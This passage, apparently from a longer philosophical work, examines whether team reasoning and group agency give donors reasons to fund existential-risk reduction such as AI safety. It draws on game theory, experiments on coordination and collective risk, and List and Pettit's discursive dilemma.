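Brian Berkey had already defended effective altruism against the charge that it neglects such reforms. He argued that effective altruists can recommend working for a reform if your effort would help to bring it about, but that it is unreasonable to expect you to neglect people you could help when too few others will join for the reform to succeed. Dietz accepts that each person should do the most good they can, but adds that the members of a group should also do the most good they can together. He thinks effective altruism is incomplete if it recognizes only the individual obligation. The effective altruism movement may be organized enough to have obligations of its own, since its members share values, attend the same conferences and often work together.

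Dietz also suggests why effective altruists might keep missing opportunities of this kind. The movement advises people to choose neglected causes, where one more person makes a larger difference, which may steer them away from political campaigns, since those tend to attract a lot of attention. He doesn't claim to know that they are missing any. When he wrote, members of Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organization, had donated about $25 million, while Hillary Clinton had outspent Donald Trump by about $370 million and lost. Berkey replied in 2019 that the critics Dietz was defending do seem to reject what effective altruists believe about individual obligations. He also argued that effective altruism's identity as a social movement gives grounds for denying that it is objectionably incomplete.

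Berkey considers efforts that help and efforts that are futile, but the most important case for existential risk is an effort with a small chance of helping, such as a $10,000 gift to AI safety. Someone who maximizes expected value will say that the gift helps, while someone who discounts small probabilities will treat it as futile. The first donor doesn't need a collective obligation as a reason to give. Dietz himself argued in 2016 that a group's reasons to do good never change what an individual ought to do, and that a reason to do one's part shouldn't add to certain similar reasons one already has. This seems right for a donor who already counts every life the gift might save, because adding the group's reason would count some of those lives twice.

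A donor who has rounded their individual reason down to zero would not be double counting if they counted the group's reason, so it might be a new reason for them. But Dietz mostly sets aside cases in which people don't know all the relevant facts, and his argument doesn't establish whether a member inherits the group's reason when their own contribution has only a tiny chance of making a difference.

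Regan's theory gives this donor a more definite test, provided they compare each plan with doing nothing. They should find out how much the willing donors could give together and what that would add to everyone else's giving. On the cautious figures for AI safety, $25 million would lower the risk by 1 in 4 million, which falls short of Condorcet's threshold. Reaching it still takes about $690 million from people prepared to do their part. Even then, some of them might buy malaria nets under the best plan, just as the fifth rescuer at the mine goes to save the other ten.

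## Team reasoning: asking "what should we do?"

Regan's cooperators all share the moral aim of bringing about the best results for everyone, but theories of team reasoning cover groups with any shared aim. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1989 that a theory of rational choice should address whether the individual or the group is the unit that acts. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed formal theories from the 1990s on.

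A team reasoner compares plans for the whole group and does their part in the best one, so their decision depends directly on the group's probability of success. But they first have to identify with the group, which means seeing the group as the agent and the decision as one for "us". They may also need assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the other members will do their part. Bacharach and Sugden disagree about both conditions, and their disagreement affects which probability a donor may use.

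### Why both players choose Hi

Team reasoning began with a game that looks too easy to need a theory. Thomas Schelling described it in 1960, and Bacharach later named it Hi-Lo. Two players choose Hi or Lo without communicating, and both always receive the same payoff:

| | The other chooses Hi | The other chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Hi | 2 each | 0 each |
| You choose Lo | 0 each | 1 each |

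Nearly everyone chooses Hi, but standard game theory can't explain why. It assumes that each player makes the best reply to what they expect the other to do. The best reply is Hi if the chance that the other player chooses Hi is above one third, and Lo if it is below. Both choosing Hi is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by switching alone, but so is both choosing Lo. To prefer Hi, you need a reason to expect the other player to choose it. They have a reason to choose it only if they expect you to, so the reasoning is circular.

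Parfit thought that Whiff and Poof, who face a similar problem, should each expect the other to push because both can see which outcome is best. Gold and Colman examine several arguments of this kind and find that none of them breaks the circle. One is that if you have no idea what the other player will do, you should give each of their choices a probability of one half, which makes Hi worth 1 on average and Lo worth 0.5. But if that argument is sound, the other player can use it too and will certainly choose Hi, which contradicts the assumption that they are equally likely to choose either. Another argument relies on the fact that the 2s stand out, but that doesn't explain why a player has a reason to do their part in the combination that stands out. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten simply added a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for all of them, and Harsanyi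 later gave it up.

Caring about the other player doesn't help either. Suppose you give your own payoff a weight of λ and the other player's a weight of 1 − λ. If both of you choose Hi, the result is worth 2λ + 2(1 − λ) = 2 to you, whatever λ is. The other numbers also stay the same because the players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so two complete altruists face the same table as two egoists.

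Team reasoning solves the problem by changing who is choosing. Its proponents call this change an agency transformation. A pair that acts as a unit has four options, and both choosing Hi is clearly the best. Each member can work this out and play their part by choosing Hi. If both identify with the pair, and both know this, neither has to start by predicting what the other will choose as an individual. Ordinary individual reasoning is the special case of a team with one member.

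The Asteroid case requires a similar change. A crew that discounts tiny probabilities will fire if it compares 10,000 shots with none, but caring more about the people at risk won't make it fire.

### Doubts about the other player

In Hi-Lo, nobody gains by letting the team down. The prisoner's dilemma adds that temptation. In the version below, each cell gives your payoff first:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
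|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | −3, 4 |
| You defect | 4, −3 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is better for you whatever the other player does. But a team that wants the highest total payoff prefers mutual cooperation (6) to mutual defection (2) or one player cooperating alone (1). Two team reasoners will both cooperate if each is sure the other is a team reasoner too.

People who merely care equally about both payoffs could still both defect here, for a total of 2 instead of 6. Each wants to raise the total, so each cooperates if the other cooperates and defects if the other defects, which leaves them with another coordination problem with two equilibria. With some other payoffs, equal concern is enough. If a lone defector received 5 and a lone cooperator 0, one person's cooperation would raise the total from 2 to 5 even if the other defected. Gifts to AI safety with linear returns are like this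 second version, since each gift helps regardless of what others give. A project that needs its full budget is more like the first.

Bacharach's theory covers players who are unsure whether the others identify with the group. He thought that whether someone does so depends on how they frame the decision, and he compared framing to seeing. Karpus and Gold (2016) illustrate this in *Team Reasoning* with a picture that can be seen as a goblet or as two faces, but not as both at once. Players tend to think in terms of "we" when some outcome would be better for everyone than one of the game's equilibria. The chance to double-cross a partner, which exists in the prisoner's dilemma but not in Hi-Lo, tends to make this less likely.

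In the model, each player independently comes to think as "we" with probability ω (omega). Those who do so know ω and choose the plan that maximizes the team's expected payoff, allowing for members who won't take part. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, works through the prisoner's dilemma on the assumption that anyone who doesn't identify defects. Under the plan "cooperate if you identify", both players cooperate with probability ω², exactly one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither does with probability (1 − ω)². For the payoffs in the table, the team's expected total is:

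6ω² + 1 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 2(1 − ω)²

When ω is above one third, this exceeds the 2 that the team gets from mutual defection. If ω is 0.5, for example, a team reasoner cooperates, and the team's expected total is 2.5. But the cooperator personally has an even chance of getting 3 or −3, which averages 0, less than the 1 that each would get if both defected. With the other payoffs, where a lone cooperator raises the total to 5, Bacharach's team reasoner cooperates even if ω is 0 and personally expects to get nothing.

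Sugden objects to both results. He sees team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage, so nobody should lose by it. His team reasoners act as a team only if they have reason to believe that the others identify with the group and will do the same. Gold and Colman take this to suggest that they won't team reason unless ω = 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate when sure of each other and defect otherwise.

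Assurance can come from a public announcement or from long experience of how people behave, but promises alone may not provide it. Robert Aumann made this point with a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each. If both hunt the stag, each gets 9. If both hunt hares, each gets 7. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only for a hunter who is at least 87.5% sure that the other will do the same. But each hunter benefits if the other hunts the stag, whatever they plan to do themselves, so both have a reason to promise to hunt it, and the promise is no evidence that they will. A funder who hopes others will pay for a project has the same motive to promise support, which is a reason to prefer binding commitments.

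### How many crews will take part

Suppose that in the Asteroid case each crew has a 20% chance of thinking as "we", and that crews that don't will stand down because they discount tiny probabilities. The chance that a given station both fires and stops the asteroid is 0.2 × 0.03%, or 0.006%. All 10,000 fail to stop it with probability 0.99994^10,000, which is about 0.55. So the plan "fire if you identify" gives the Earth a 45% chance of surviving, compared with 95% if everyone fires. Other values of ω give:

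| Chance that each crew takes part (ω) | Stations firing on average | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 3% |
| 5% | 500 | 14% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 45% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 78% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 95% |

A team reasoner who expects a fifth of the crews to take part may use a 45% chance of success when comparing plans, and must weigh it against firing about 2,000 shots. The 95% chance belongs to a plan the team can't carry out. Even so, a team that ignores chances below 0.1% has a reason to fire as long as ω is above about 1 in 3,000. In Sugden's stricter version, none of the crews fires if they have no assurance about each other, even though the plan has a 45% chance of saving them all.

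The group's chance of success also shouldn't include what other people would achieve anyway. Suppose the other 8,000 crews maximize expected value and fire without team reasoning. The Earth then has a 91% chance of surviving without the team, and the 2,000 team reasoners raise it to 95%, so their plan adds about 4 percentage points.

Bacharach's assumption that people come to identify with the group independently of each other also matters. If a single broadcast moved either every crew or none to identify with the group, and had a 20% chance of working, the Earth's chance of survival before the broadcast would be 19% instead of 45%. A crew that noticed it had been moved could then infer that all the others had been too, which would raise its estimate to 95%. This inference resembles evidential reasoning, but the crew draws it from how it has come to see the problem, before deciding what to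 do.

For donors, ω determines how much money the group will raise. Suppose a million people could each give $10,000 to AI safety and returns stay linear. They would raise the $690 million needed to meet Condorcet's threshold if about 6.9% of them gave, but they would raise the $10 billion needed to meet Buffon's only if everyone gave.

When a project has a minimum cost, small errors about ω can waste a lot of money. Suppose a project needs $1 billion and 200,000 people are each considering a $10,000 gift. If each has a 55% chance of giving, about 110,000 will give and the project will almost certainly go ahead. If each has a 45% chance, about 90,000 will give and the fund will almost certainly fall short. The $900 million then achieves nothing unless the organizers return it. A team reasoner therefore needs good evidence about how many people will take part, not just a rough belief that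 "many of us" will help.

### Mutual benefit when most beneficiaries don't exist yet

Sugden's other condition, mutual benefit, raises a separate difficulty for existential risk, because most of the people who would benefit haven't been born. Gold's *Team Reasoning*, a handbook chapter on the theory's open questions, gives Sugden's 2015 definition of the condition. Every player must receive more than they could guarantee themselves whatever the others did, and each player's participation must be needed for these higher payoffs.

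The crews in the Asteroid case easily meet the first part, since they will die if nobody fires. Whether they meet the second part depends on what "needed" means. If a crew is needed only when the benefit would disappear without it, no crew is needed. If a crew is needed whenever it adds something, all of them are needed, but the last one adds 0.0015 percentage points, which a discounting crew treats as nothing.

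Donors have more trouble with the first part. If 100,000 people gave $10,000 each and together lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, each would be paying $10,000 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, even if the whole reduction came within their lifetimes. That is worthwhile only for someone who values their life at $1 billion or more. If a billion people paid $1 each instead, they would need to value their lives at only $100,000 or more, and many would gladly pay. Mutual benefit among people alive today can therefore justify a small contribution from nearly everyone, perhaps through taxes, but it can hardly justify large gifts from a few people.

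Future people can't make up the difference by joining the team, because nothing they do can benefit today's donors. If each generation protected the next, later generations would gain, since they might not exist otherwise. But the present generation would get nothing more in return for protecting the next one, because it already has the benefit of whatever its ancestors did for it.

A defender of Sugden's theory could answer that payoffs needn't be selfish. Karpus and Gold note that the numbers in a game represent the players' own preferences and goals. A donor who wants humanity to survive the next thousand years benefits, in this sense, when a joint effort makes survival more likely. Existential risk work can therefore count as mutually beneficial, but only among people who already value that outcome enough to contribute their share.

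Bacharach's theory can include future people without this step. He thought the group's aim might leave some members worse off, and he hoped to explain why members of nationalist movements are willing to die for the cause. Gold suggests describing the team in such cases, the people who act, as smaller than the group whose interests they promote. On that description, the team could consist of today's donors and researchers, while the group includes everyone who might live later. Only the team's members count towards ω, however many people are in the group.

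Sugden later relaxed his theory so that an existing convention can be a solution for a team even if something else would be better for everyone. In Hi-Lo, two players who always choose Lo get 1 each, which is more than either could guarantee alone. The revised theory allows them to keep choosing Lo. Likewise, donors who have settled on funding malaria nets could be reasoning soundly as a team even if they would all prefer to fund something else together.

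### Why anyone should think as "we"

Bacharach and Sugden both explain what people should do once they identify with a group, but neither thinks that rationality requires them to identify with it. Bacharach treats identification as a psychological process, not a choice. Sugden thinks people may choose to endorse team reasoning, and that someone with full assurance about the others may still decline.

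Hurley thought that people can rationally choose the unit of agency. She wrote that I can see, as an individual, that a group I belong to could bring about outcomes I prefer to any I could achieve alone. I should then act as part of that group. This sounds promising for a donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe but thinks their own gift is futile.

Gold and Colman see a difficulty with choosing a unit of agency by how well it serves goals, because a goal always belongs to someone. If people judge by their individual goals, they have already given the individual priority before they choose. Pointing out that individuals make the choices doesn't justify that priority. Strictly speaking, the one who chooses is a person at a particular moment, and few people think that the goals of the moment should outrank those of a whole life.

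Hurley's proposal also makes the marginal probability matter again for a donor who discounts small probabilities. A group may be able to lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, but one person's decision to join lowers it only by that person's own contribution, here 1 in 10 billion. A donor who judges the decision to join by its effects rounds this to zero, as before. To get a different answer, the donor has to consider the question as a member of the group already.

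In *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018), Browne argues, against Hurley, that people can gain the advantages of coordination and cooperation without becoming team members, and will often do better as individuals. She adds that the conditions that make team reasoning rational for a member also make membership unnecessary. In Hi-Lo, for example, if you have enough assurance that the other player will choose Hi, Hi is already your best reply as an individual. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a selfish individual who is sure that the other player will cooperate has a reason to defect.

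Browne's criticism is strongest against using team reasoning to persuade expected value maximizers to fire in the Asteroid case, because they would fire anyway. It is weaker for crews that discount, since no amount of assurance gives them an individual reason to fire. Joining the team would change their decision, but Hurley's argument still gives them no reason to join.

Elizabeth Anderson proposed a different answer in 2001, which Schinner (2024) reconstructs in *The Rationality of Team Reasoning* using Korsgaard's work on identity. On this account, a person's reasons depend partly on the social groups they identify with, such as a profession, a nation or a political party. Someone who acts as a member of a group commits to acting only on reasons that every member could act on. A party member can't skip an election on the grounds that one vote won't matter, since the party would lose if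 all its members reasoned that way. But the same person, considered as an independent agent, has a reason to stay at home.

A donor who identified with humanity could similarly reject "my gift is too small to matter" because not everyone could act on that reason. It is difficult to show that people should identify with humanity and put that identity first. Anderson holds that morality requires people to identify with a community that includes all their narrower ones, but admits having no argument that rationality requires it. Schinner finds this gap decisive, and argues that Korsgaard's own theory could fill it only by giving up team reasoning.

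Schinner illustrates conflicting loyalties with a footballer who belongs to both a team and a political party and has a match during voting hours. Donors can face the same conflict. Someone may see both malaria prevention and catastrophe prevention as things "we" do. They can use team reasoning to work out how to be a good member of either group, but not to decide which group should get the $10,000.

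Gold and Colman conclude that instrumental rationality, which covers only how to achieve given ends, can't show by itself that people ought to identify with a group. They think morality is the most promising source of such an argument. David Gauthier has long argued that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be rational, but he concedes that he hasn't yet shown that the morality of fair cooperation is part of rational choice.

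A person can therefore understand existential risk, decline to treat it as "our" problem, and make no mistake in reasoning. Gold uses shopping for fruit to illustrate how people come to act on a consideration. In the 1980s, many shoppers cared whether an orange came from South Africa, while others read the same label and didn't treat it as relevant to their choice. Similarly, telling someone that humanity faces a common danger may only make them aware of it, without making them treat it as relevant to what they do. Showing that they ought to join the effort takes a moral argument, and that argument may itself supply most of the reason to join. If it convinces them to maximize expected value impartially, for instance, they will give without any team reasoning.

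### Team reasoning without a team

Players may also be able to reach the same choices without treating the group as an agent. Many team reasoning theorists held that no credible change in individual motives could reproduce their results. Altruism and dislike of inequality both fail in Hi-Lo, because the players' payoffs are already equal in every cell. In 2021 the philosopher Hein Duijf proved that a less familiar motive succeeds, in which players care about which group actions they take part in.

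In Duijf's model, a player's motivation is the sum of two terms. One is their own payoff, multiplied by a weight γ. The other is the best result the team could achieve if the player acts as they do, multiplied by a weight δ. Someone who plays Hi has done their part in a combination worth 2, even if the other player lets them down, while someone who plays Lo can at best have taken part in a combination worth 1. If γ is 1 and δ is 2, the player's motivation in Hi-Lo is:

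| | The other chooses Hi | The other chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Hi | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| You choose Lo | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

Hi is now better whatever the other player does, so ordinary best-reply reasoning is enough. This holds whenever δ is larger than γ. Duijf also proved a general result for games in which every player belongs to the team and a single combination of actions is best for it. If the players care only about the group actions they take part in, that combination is the only Nash equilibrium.

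This weakens one argument for treating groups as agents. People who choose Hi, or who give to a common fund when their own gift hardly matters, may be reasoning as parts of a larger agent, or they may be individuals who want to take part in something good. We can't tell which from their choices alone. A donor who finds it strange to call 100,000 strangers an agent can still act as a team reasoner would.

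The result doesn't show that groups are never agents, or that the two ways of reaching a decision are the same. Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, criticize theories that analyse shared intentions in terms of individual states of mind, because the core of such theories implies that all Nash equilibrium behavior is the product of a shared intention, even when two players are stuck on Lo. They hold that an intention is collective because of the team reasoning that leads to it. Duijf leaves open whether his players can do without collective reasoning entirely, since they need to know what is best for the team and may have to think as a team to work that out.

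The motive in Duijf's model also doesn't depend on how many others will help. A crew that cares only about taking part in the best possible group action will fire because 10,000 shots would have a 95% chance of success, even if it knows that every other crew is asleep. In this it resembles Roemer's lone Kantian more than Bacharach's team reasoner. A version that allowed for ω would have to value the plan by its chance of success given how many crews are likely to take part, which is 45% if a fifth of them do. It would still need a reason why a person should care about taking part when their own part adds almost nothing to the plan's success.

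## Experiments on team reasoning

A choice alone doesn't show how someone reasoned, so experimenters test team reasoning with games in which it and rival theories predict different choices. The main rival is cognitive hierarchy theory, according to which people try to think one step ahead of each other. Level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose the best reply to a level-0 player, level-2 players choose the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. Supporters usually assume that most people are at level 1 or 2.

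Hi-Lo experiments can't distinguish team reasoning from cognitive hierarchy theory, because Hi is also the best reply to a player who chooses at random. Cognitive hierarchy theory describes people who aren't fully rational, so Gold and Colman's objection that a rational partner wouldn't choose at random doesn't apply here.

### Passing up a pound

*Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) reports the first published test of team reasoning, with 81 people in Leicester, most of them undergraduates. Each person played each of five games once with an anonymous partner and received cash for one game, picked at random. Every game had three options and a single Nash equilibrium, but both players would earn more if they both chose a different option, the team option. In the first game, two players who both chose the team option got £8 each, while two who both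 chose the equilibrium option got £6 each. But a player whose partner chose the team option could get £9 by choosing the third option.

The last column of the table, worked out from the payoffs, gives the choice of a level-1 player:

| Game | Chose the team option | Chose the equilibrium option | Best choice against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 15% | third option |
| 2 | 57% | 40% | equilibrium option |
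| 3 | 56% | 5% | team option or third option |
| 4 | 86% | 7% | team option |
| 5 | 54% | 46% | equilibrium option |

Game 5 is much better evidence of team reasoning than Game 4, where 86% chose the team option but a level-1 player would have chosen it too. In Game 5 the equilibrium option pays more whatever the partner does, so nobody above level 0 should choose the team option, yet 54% did. About four in five of them expected their partner to do the same, so they were giving up an extra pound they could have expected from the equilibrium option.

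Karpus and Gold mention Sugden's suggestion that a population of 50% team reasoners, 40% level-1 players and 10% random choosers would produce results like these. In that population, 53% would choose the team option in Games 1, 2 and 5, and 93% would in Game 4, which is close to what participants chose.

These games are weaker evidence against the explanation that players act from ordinary concern for each other. In Game 5, a person who cared equally about both payoffs and expected the partner to choose the team option would choose it too, because the pair would then get £16 instead of £14.

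### Three tens and a nine

Concern for the partner makes no difference if both players always receive the same amount. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) used such games in *Explaining Focal Points*. In one, players see four options worth 10, 10, 10 and 9, and win only if both choose the same one. They can't tell the tens apart. A level-1 player, who assumes the partner chooses at random, picks a ten because it is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 2.25 for the nine. A team reasoner picks the nine, because two people who both pick it are sure of 9, while two who both pick a ten match only a third of the time and average 3.3.

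The researchers ran one experiment in Amsterdam, where the results favoured team reasoning, and another in Nottingham, where they favoured cognitive hierarchy theory. The researchers suspected that other tasks in the same sessions had influenced people. The Amsterdam tasks involved picking the odd one out, while the Nottingham tasks gave people more scope to pick favourites. If so, a few minutes of unrelated questions can change which theory the results favour.

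Even the Amsterdam result is ambiguous. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, point out that a level-1 player might see only two options, "a ten" and "the nine". If the partner is equally likely to choose either, the nine has an expected payoff of 4.5 and a ten about 1.7, so this player picks the nine too.

Bardsley and Ule therefore tried a game in which mistakes are expensive. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that many points, and if they don't, each loses the larger number. Each point was worth half a euro. The pair does best if both choose 10. But against a partner who chooses at random, choosing 10 loses 8 points on average, while choosing 2 or 3 loses only 5.2. Of 44 people in Amsterdam, 64% chose 10 and 7% chose 2 or 3. When the same people knew that a computer would choose their partner's number at random,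 only 14% chose 10, so they clearly didn't expect a human partner to choose at random.

Some players might have chosen 10 only because it stands out. To check this, Bardsley and Ule gave 90 other people versions in which small arithmetic puzzles made 7, 8 or 5 the best number for the pair. Forty-four of them chose the best number. Forty-four also chose it when a computer made their partner's choice and was certain to pick it, so most of those who missed it probably had trouble with the puzzle rather than doubts about their partner.

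This is good evidence against the version of cognitive hierarchy theory in which level-0 players choose at random. But some versions assume that level-0 players go for the largest prize. A level-1 player would then choose 10 in the first experiment, just as a team reasoner would.

In other games, team reasoning predicted people's choices poorly. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2013) asked pairs to choose the same slice of a pie, again with no way to tell two of the three slices apart. When those two were worth 10 to each player and the third was worth 11, 96% chose the third. When the third was worth 9, only 18% chose it, although team reasoning recommends it because two people choosing between the other slices would match only half the time and average 5. Over 11 games, the slice that team reasoning recommended was the most popular in seven. Smerilli found that team reasoning fails when its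 solution is worse for everyone than the alternatives and isn't more equal.

Faillo and his co-authors suggest that some people think about what is best for the pair but ignore how likely they are to match. Another possible explanation, from Karpus and Gold, is that teams first rule out any outcome that is worse for everyone, then look for one that stands out. This fits the results from the pie experiments but not those from Amsterdam, where the nine was the most popular choice. If theorists can adjust what a team wants after seeing the results, the theory becomes very hard to refute.

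Experiments with other games haven't settled the matter. Butler's *A choice for ‘me’ or for ‘us’?* (2012) develops a model of how large the benefits of cooperation must be relative to its costs before team reasoners should cooperate. Colman and Gold report that Butler tested 25 assorted games with two options per player, and then 20 prisoner's dilemmas and 20 games of Chicken, where the worst outcome is for neither player to give way. The choices were consistent with team reasoning in general, but ω, the probability that a player thinks as "we", did not predict how many people would cooperate, although it should under Bacharach's model. This is a reason for caution about the survival figures for different values of ω in the Asteroid case, because they show what a careful team reasoner would calculate, and actual people may not calculate that way.

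In 2014, Colman, Pulford and Lawrence used larger games with unequal payoffs and found signs of several kinds of reasoning. Level-1 reasoning predicted choices best, especially when each player had four options. Pulford and co-authors (2017) compared six theories using the Centipede game, in which two players take turns to cooperate or defect. Four theories failed, leaving team reasoning and fuzzy-trace theory, according to which people decide by the gist of a situation instead of its exact numbers.

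### What makes people think as "we"

The description of a game can matter as much as its payoffs. Colman and colleagues also gave their 81 participants four short stories with five options each. In a story about collecting money for charity with a friend, 59% chose the option with the highest total for the pair, compared with 22% in a story about online poker with a classmate. In both cases the players themselves kept the money.

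Psychologists have long found that people cooperate more when experimenters emphasize a shared identity, for example by telling a group of women that the study compares women with men. Colman and colleagues cite three experiments by De Cremer and Van Vugt suggesting that this happens because people come to value the common good more, not because they trust each other more. If that holds for donors, identifying with humanity might lead someone to give more without making them more confident that others will.

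Similarity alone seems to have only a weak influence on whether people identify with a group. Colman and Gold cite experiments from the 1990s in which people identified with a group more strongly when its members stood to gain or lose together than when they merely resembled each other. Bardsley and Ule likewise suggest that their players may have thought as "we" because they always won or lost together. Everyone would share the loss in an extinction, so existential risk might also lead people to identify as a group. But the threats in the older experiments came from people outside the group, and it isn't clear that a threat like an asteroid would have the same effect.

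Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, tried to produce group identification directly. They paid 632 students to play coordination games online, with options like the tens and nines. Before playing, half of the students counted words such as "we" and "our" in a text. They also learned that their partner was a student of the same nationality with the same preference in the 2016 US presidential race, and that a single roll of a die would decide whether both partners' winnings were trebled. The other half counted words such as "they" and had a separate roll for each partner. On a scale of overlapping circles that measures how close people feel to someone, the first half averaged 3.3 and the second 3.1, a difference that could easily be chance. The two halves made the team's choice about equally often, 4.8 and 4.9 times in ten games.

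Students who felt closer to their partner made the team's choice slightly more often, with a correlation of 0.18. That accounts for only about 3% of the variation between people, and it doesn't show that closeness causes team reasoning.

The failed attempt also bears on whether people coordinate by evidential reasoning, that is, by treating their own choice as a sign of what a similar partner will do. The first half judged their partners more similar to themselves, but this had no effect on how they played.

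In a second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory with a friend and played 20 games, either with the friend or with a stranger. Friends felt much closer to each other than strangers did, but they made the team's choice about as often, 10.0 times compared with 9.6. They also matched slightly less often and earned slightly less, but these differences were small. As in the first experiment, strangers who felt closer to their partner made the team's choice more often. Friends instead chose according to what they thought their partner was aiming for, which they guessed poorly.

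Thom and colleagues then sorted the players by their overall pattern of choices. They classed 46% of those playing with strangers as team reasoners, but only 21% of those playing with friends. This difference is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal averages, and they chose this analysis only after seeing the first results. The team reasoners also didn't feel significantly closer to their partners than the other players did. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that people need to know each other well to reason as a team, which matters for donors who will never meet.

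In-person contact may not matter much either. Every player in the laboratory had to stand next to their partner before the games began, yet the figure for strangers there was 46%, only a little above the 40% for people online who never saw each other. However, the laboratory and online games were different.

Bacharach expected the temptation to exploit a partner to make people less likely to think as "we". Smerilli developed this into a model in which people switch back and forth between "I" and "we". The experiments by Colman and colleagues can't test how strong the effect is, because in all five games a player could gain exactly £1 by letting down a partner who chose the team option. About half the players resisted that temptation, but they might not have done so if the gain had been £100.

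### From pairs to large groups

Whether people reason as a team is a separate question from whether they should. Even if every student in Leicester had chosen the team option, a critic could still call them all irrational. But someone who has already decided to reason as a team needs to know how many others will do the same, and experiments could help estimate that. If the 40% from the online games applied to the 10,000 crews in the Asteroid case, the plan "fire if you identify" would give the Earth a 70% chance of surviving.

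Relying on that number would be a mistake. The experiments above involved two people who knew all the payoffs, and either could ruin the result. Nobody had to decide whether to contribute to an effort when doing so would almost certainly make no difference.

The experiments closest to existential risk are collective-risk games, which researchers have mostly used to study climate change. In the best-known one, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008, students played in groups of six, and each student started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and everyone saw what the others had paid. If the group collected €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target,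 as did one of the ten facing a 50% risk and none of the ten facing a 10% risk.

The players had good reason to respond to the risk as they did. If everyone pays €20, each is left with €20. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. A group facing a 10% risk was therefore better off not paying. This doesn't hold for a 0.1% risk of extinction, because the possible loss is vastly larger than the cost of preventing it. The results also don't distinguish team reasoning from self-interest, because when the risk is 90% and the other five have paid €100 between them, a selfish player and a team reasoner should both pay the last €20.

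It is more worrying that half of the groups failed at 90% risk. They lost money they could have protected, even though each group had only six members, a known target and a report after every round. People working on existential risk have none of these advantages.

Not knowing the target may harm cooperation most. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published a similar experiment with groups of ten in 2012. Most groups prevented a catastrophe when players knew exactly how much the group had to contribute, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only a range. A player who knows the target can see that the group will fail without their share. If the target is uncertain, each extra euro makes success only a little more likely, and a selfish player gains more by keeping it. Someone who counted the benefit to the whole group might still pay, but a person who ignores small probabilities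 could stop, as a selfish player would, because no single contribution seems to change the outcome.

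## Group agents: foundations, research organizations and governments

Team reasoners think as if their group were making one choice, and some groups actually do make one. When a foundation's trustees decide how to spend $1 billion, their decision makes as much difference as the whole sum can make, which on the cautious figures for AI safety is a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The trustees don't need an argument for using the group's probability instead of a smaller one, because the marginal probability for a choice about the whole budget is the same as the collective success probability.

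The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known account of such groups. Their book *Group Agency* (2011) defines an agent as anything that has beliefs and aims and acts on its beliefs to further its aims. They argue that a company, a court or a government can be an agent if its members have procedures for forming joint beliefs and aims and for acting on them, which a crowd of strangers lacks.

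### Three trustees and a majority vote

The obvious procedure is a majority vote on every question, but List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that it can fail even if every member reasons perfectly. Suppose a foundation has three trustees, who agree that it should fund AI safety if, and only if, the risk is serious and money would reduce it:

| | Is the risk serious? | Would money reduce it? | Fund the work? |
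|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed a version of it in courts with several judges.

List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgments if it allows members to hold any consistent views, gives them equal weight, and settles every question in the same way from their views on that question. The trustees therefore have to give up at least one of these requirements. If they voted only on the premises and deduced the conclusion, they would fund the work against the wishes of two of them. If they voted only on the conclusion, they would refuse the money without agreeing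 on a reason.

With three premises, a group can reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose the trustees also require that nobody else would pay for the work, and each trustee denies a different premise. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so a foundation that votes on premises funds a project that all three trustees oppose. Pettit argues from such cases that a group needs a view of its own that fits its earlier commitments. If the trustees told applicants in spring that the risk was serious and in summer that money would reduce it, they can't reject every applicant in autumn without retracting one of those statements.

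Probabilities raise the same difficulty. Suppose the trustees estimate what $1 billion would achieve:

| | Risk of catastrophe | Share of the risk that $1 billion would remove | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ben | 1% | 0.001% | 1 in 10 million |
| Chloe | 0.001% | 1% | 1 in 10 million |

If they multiply the middle estimates in the first two columns, they get 1 in 10,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768, but the middle estimate in the last column is 1 in 10 million, which is below it. The foundation has no probability for anyone to adopt until they agree on a method.

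An individualist will reply that the example contains only three people and a rule for combining their votes, and that "the foundation believes" is shorthand for whatever the rule produces. List and Pettit accept that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members and how they organize themselves. But they deny that anyone can work out the group's view on a question just from the members' views on that question, so people who deal with the foundation have to pay attention to its own record.

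Whether groups are ever agents matters little for the choice of probability. Either way, the trustees control $1 billion, and when Ben and Chloe disagree, Ana's vote decides where all of it goes.

### A foundation's budget and its single grants

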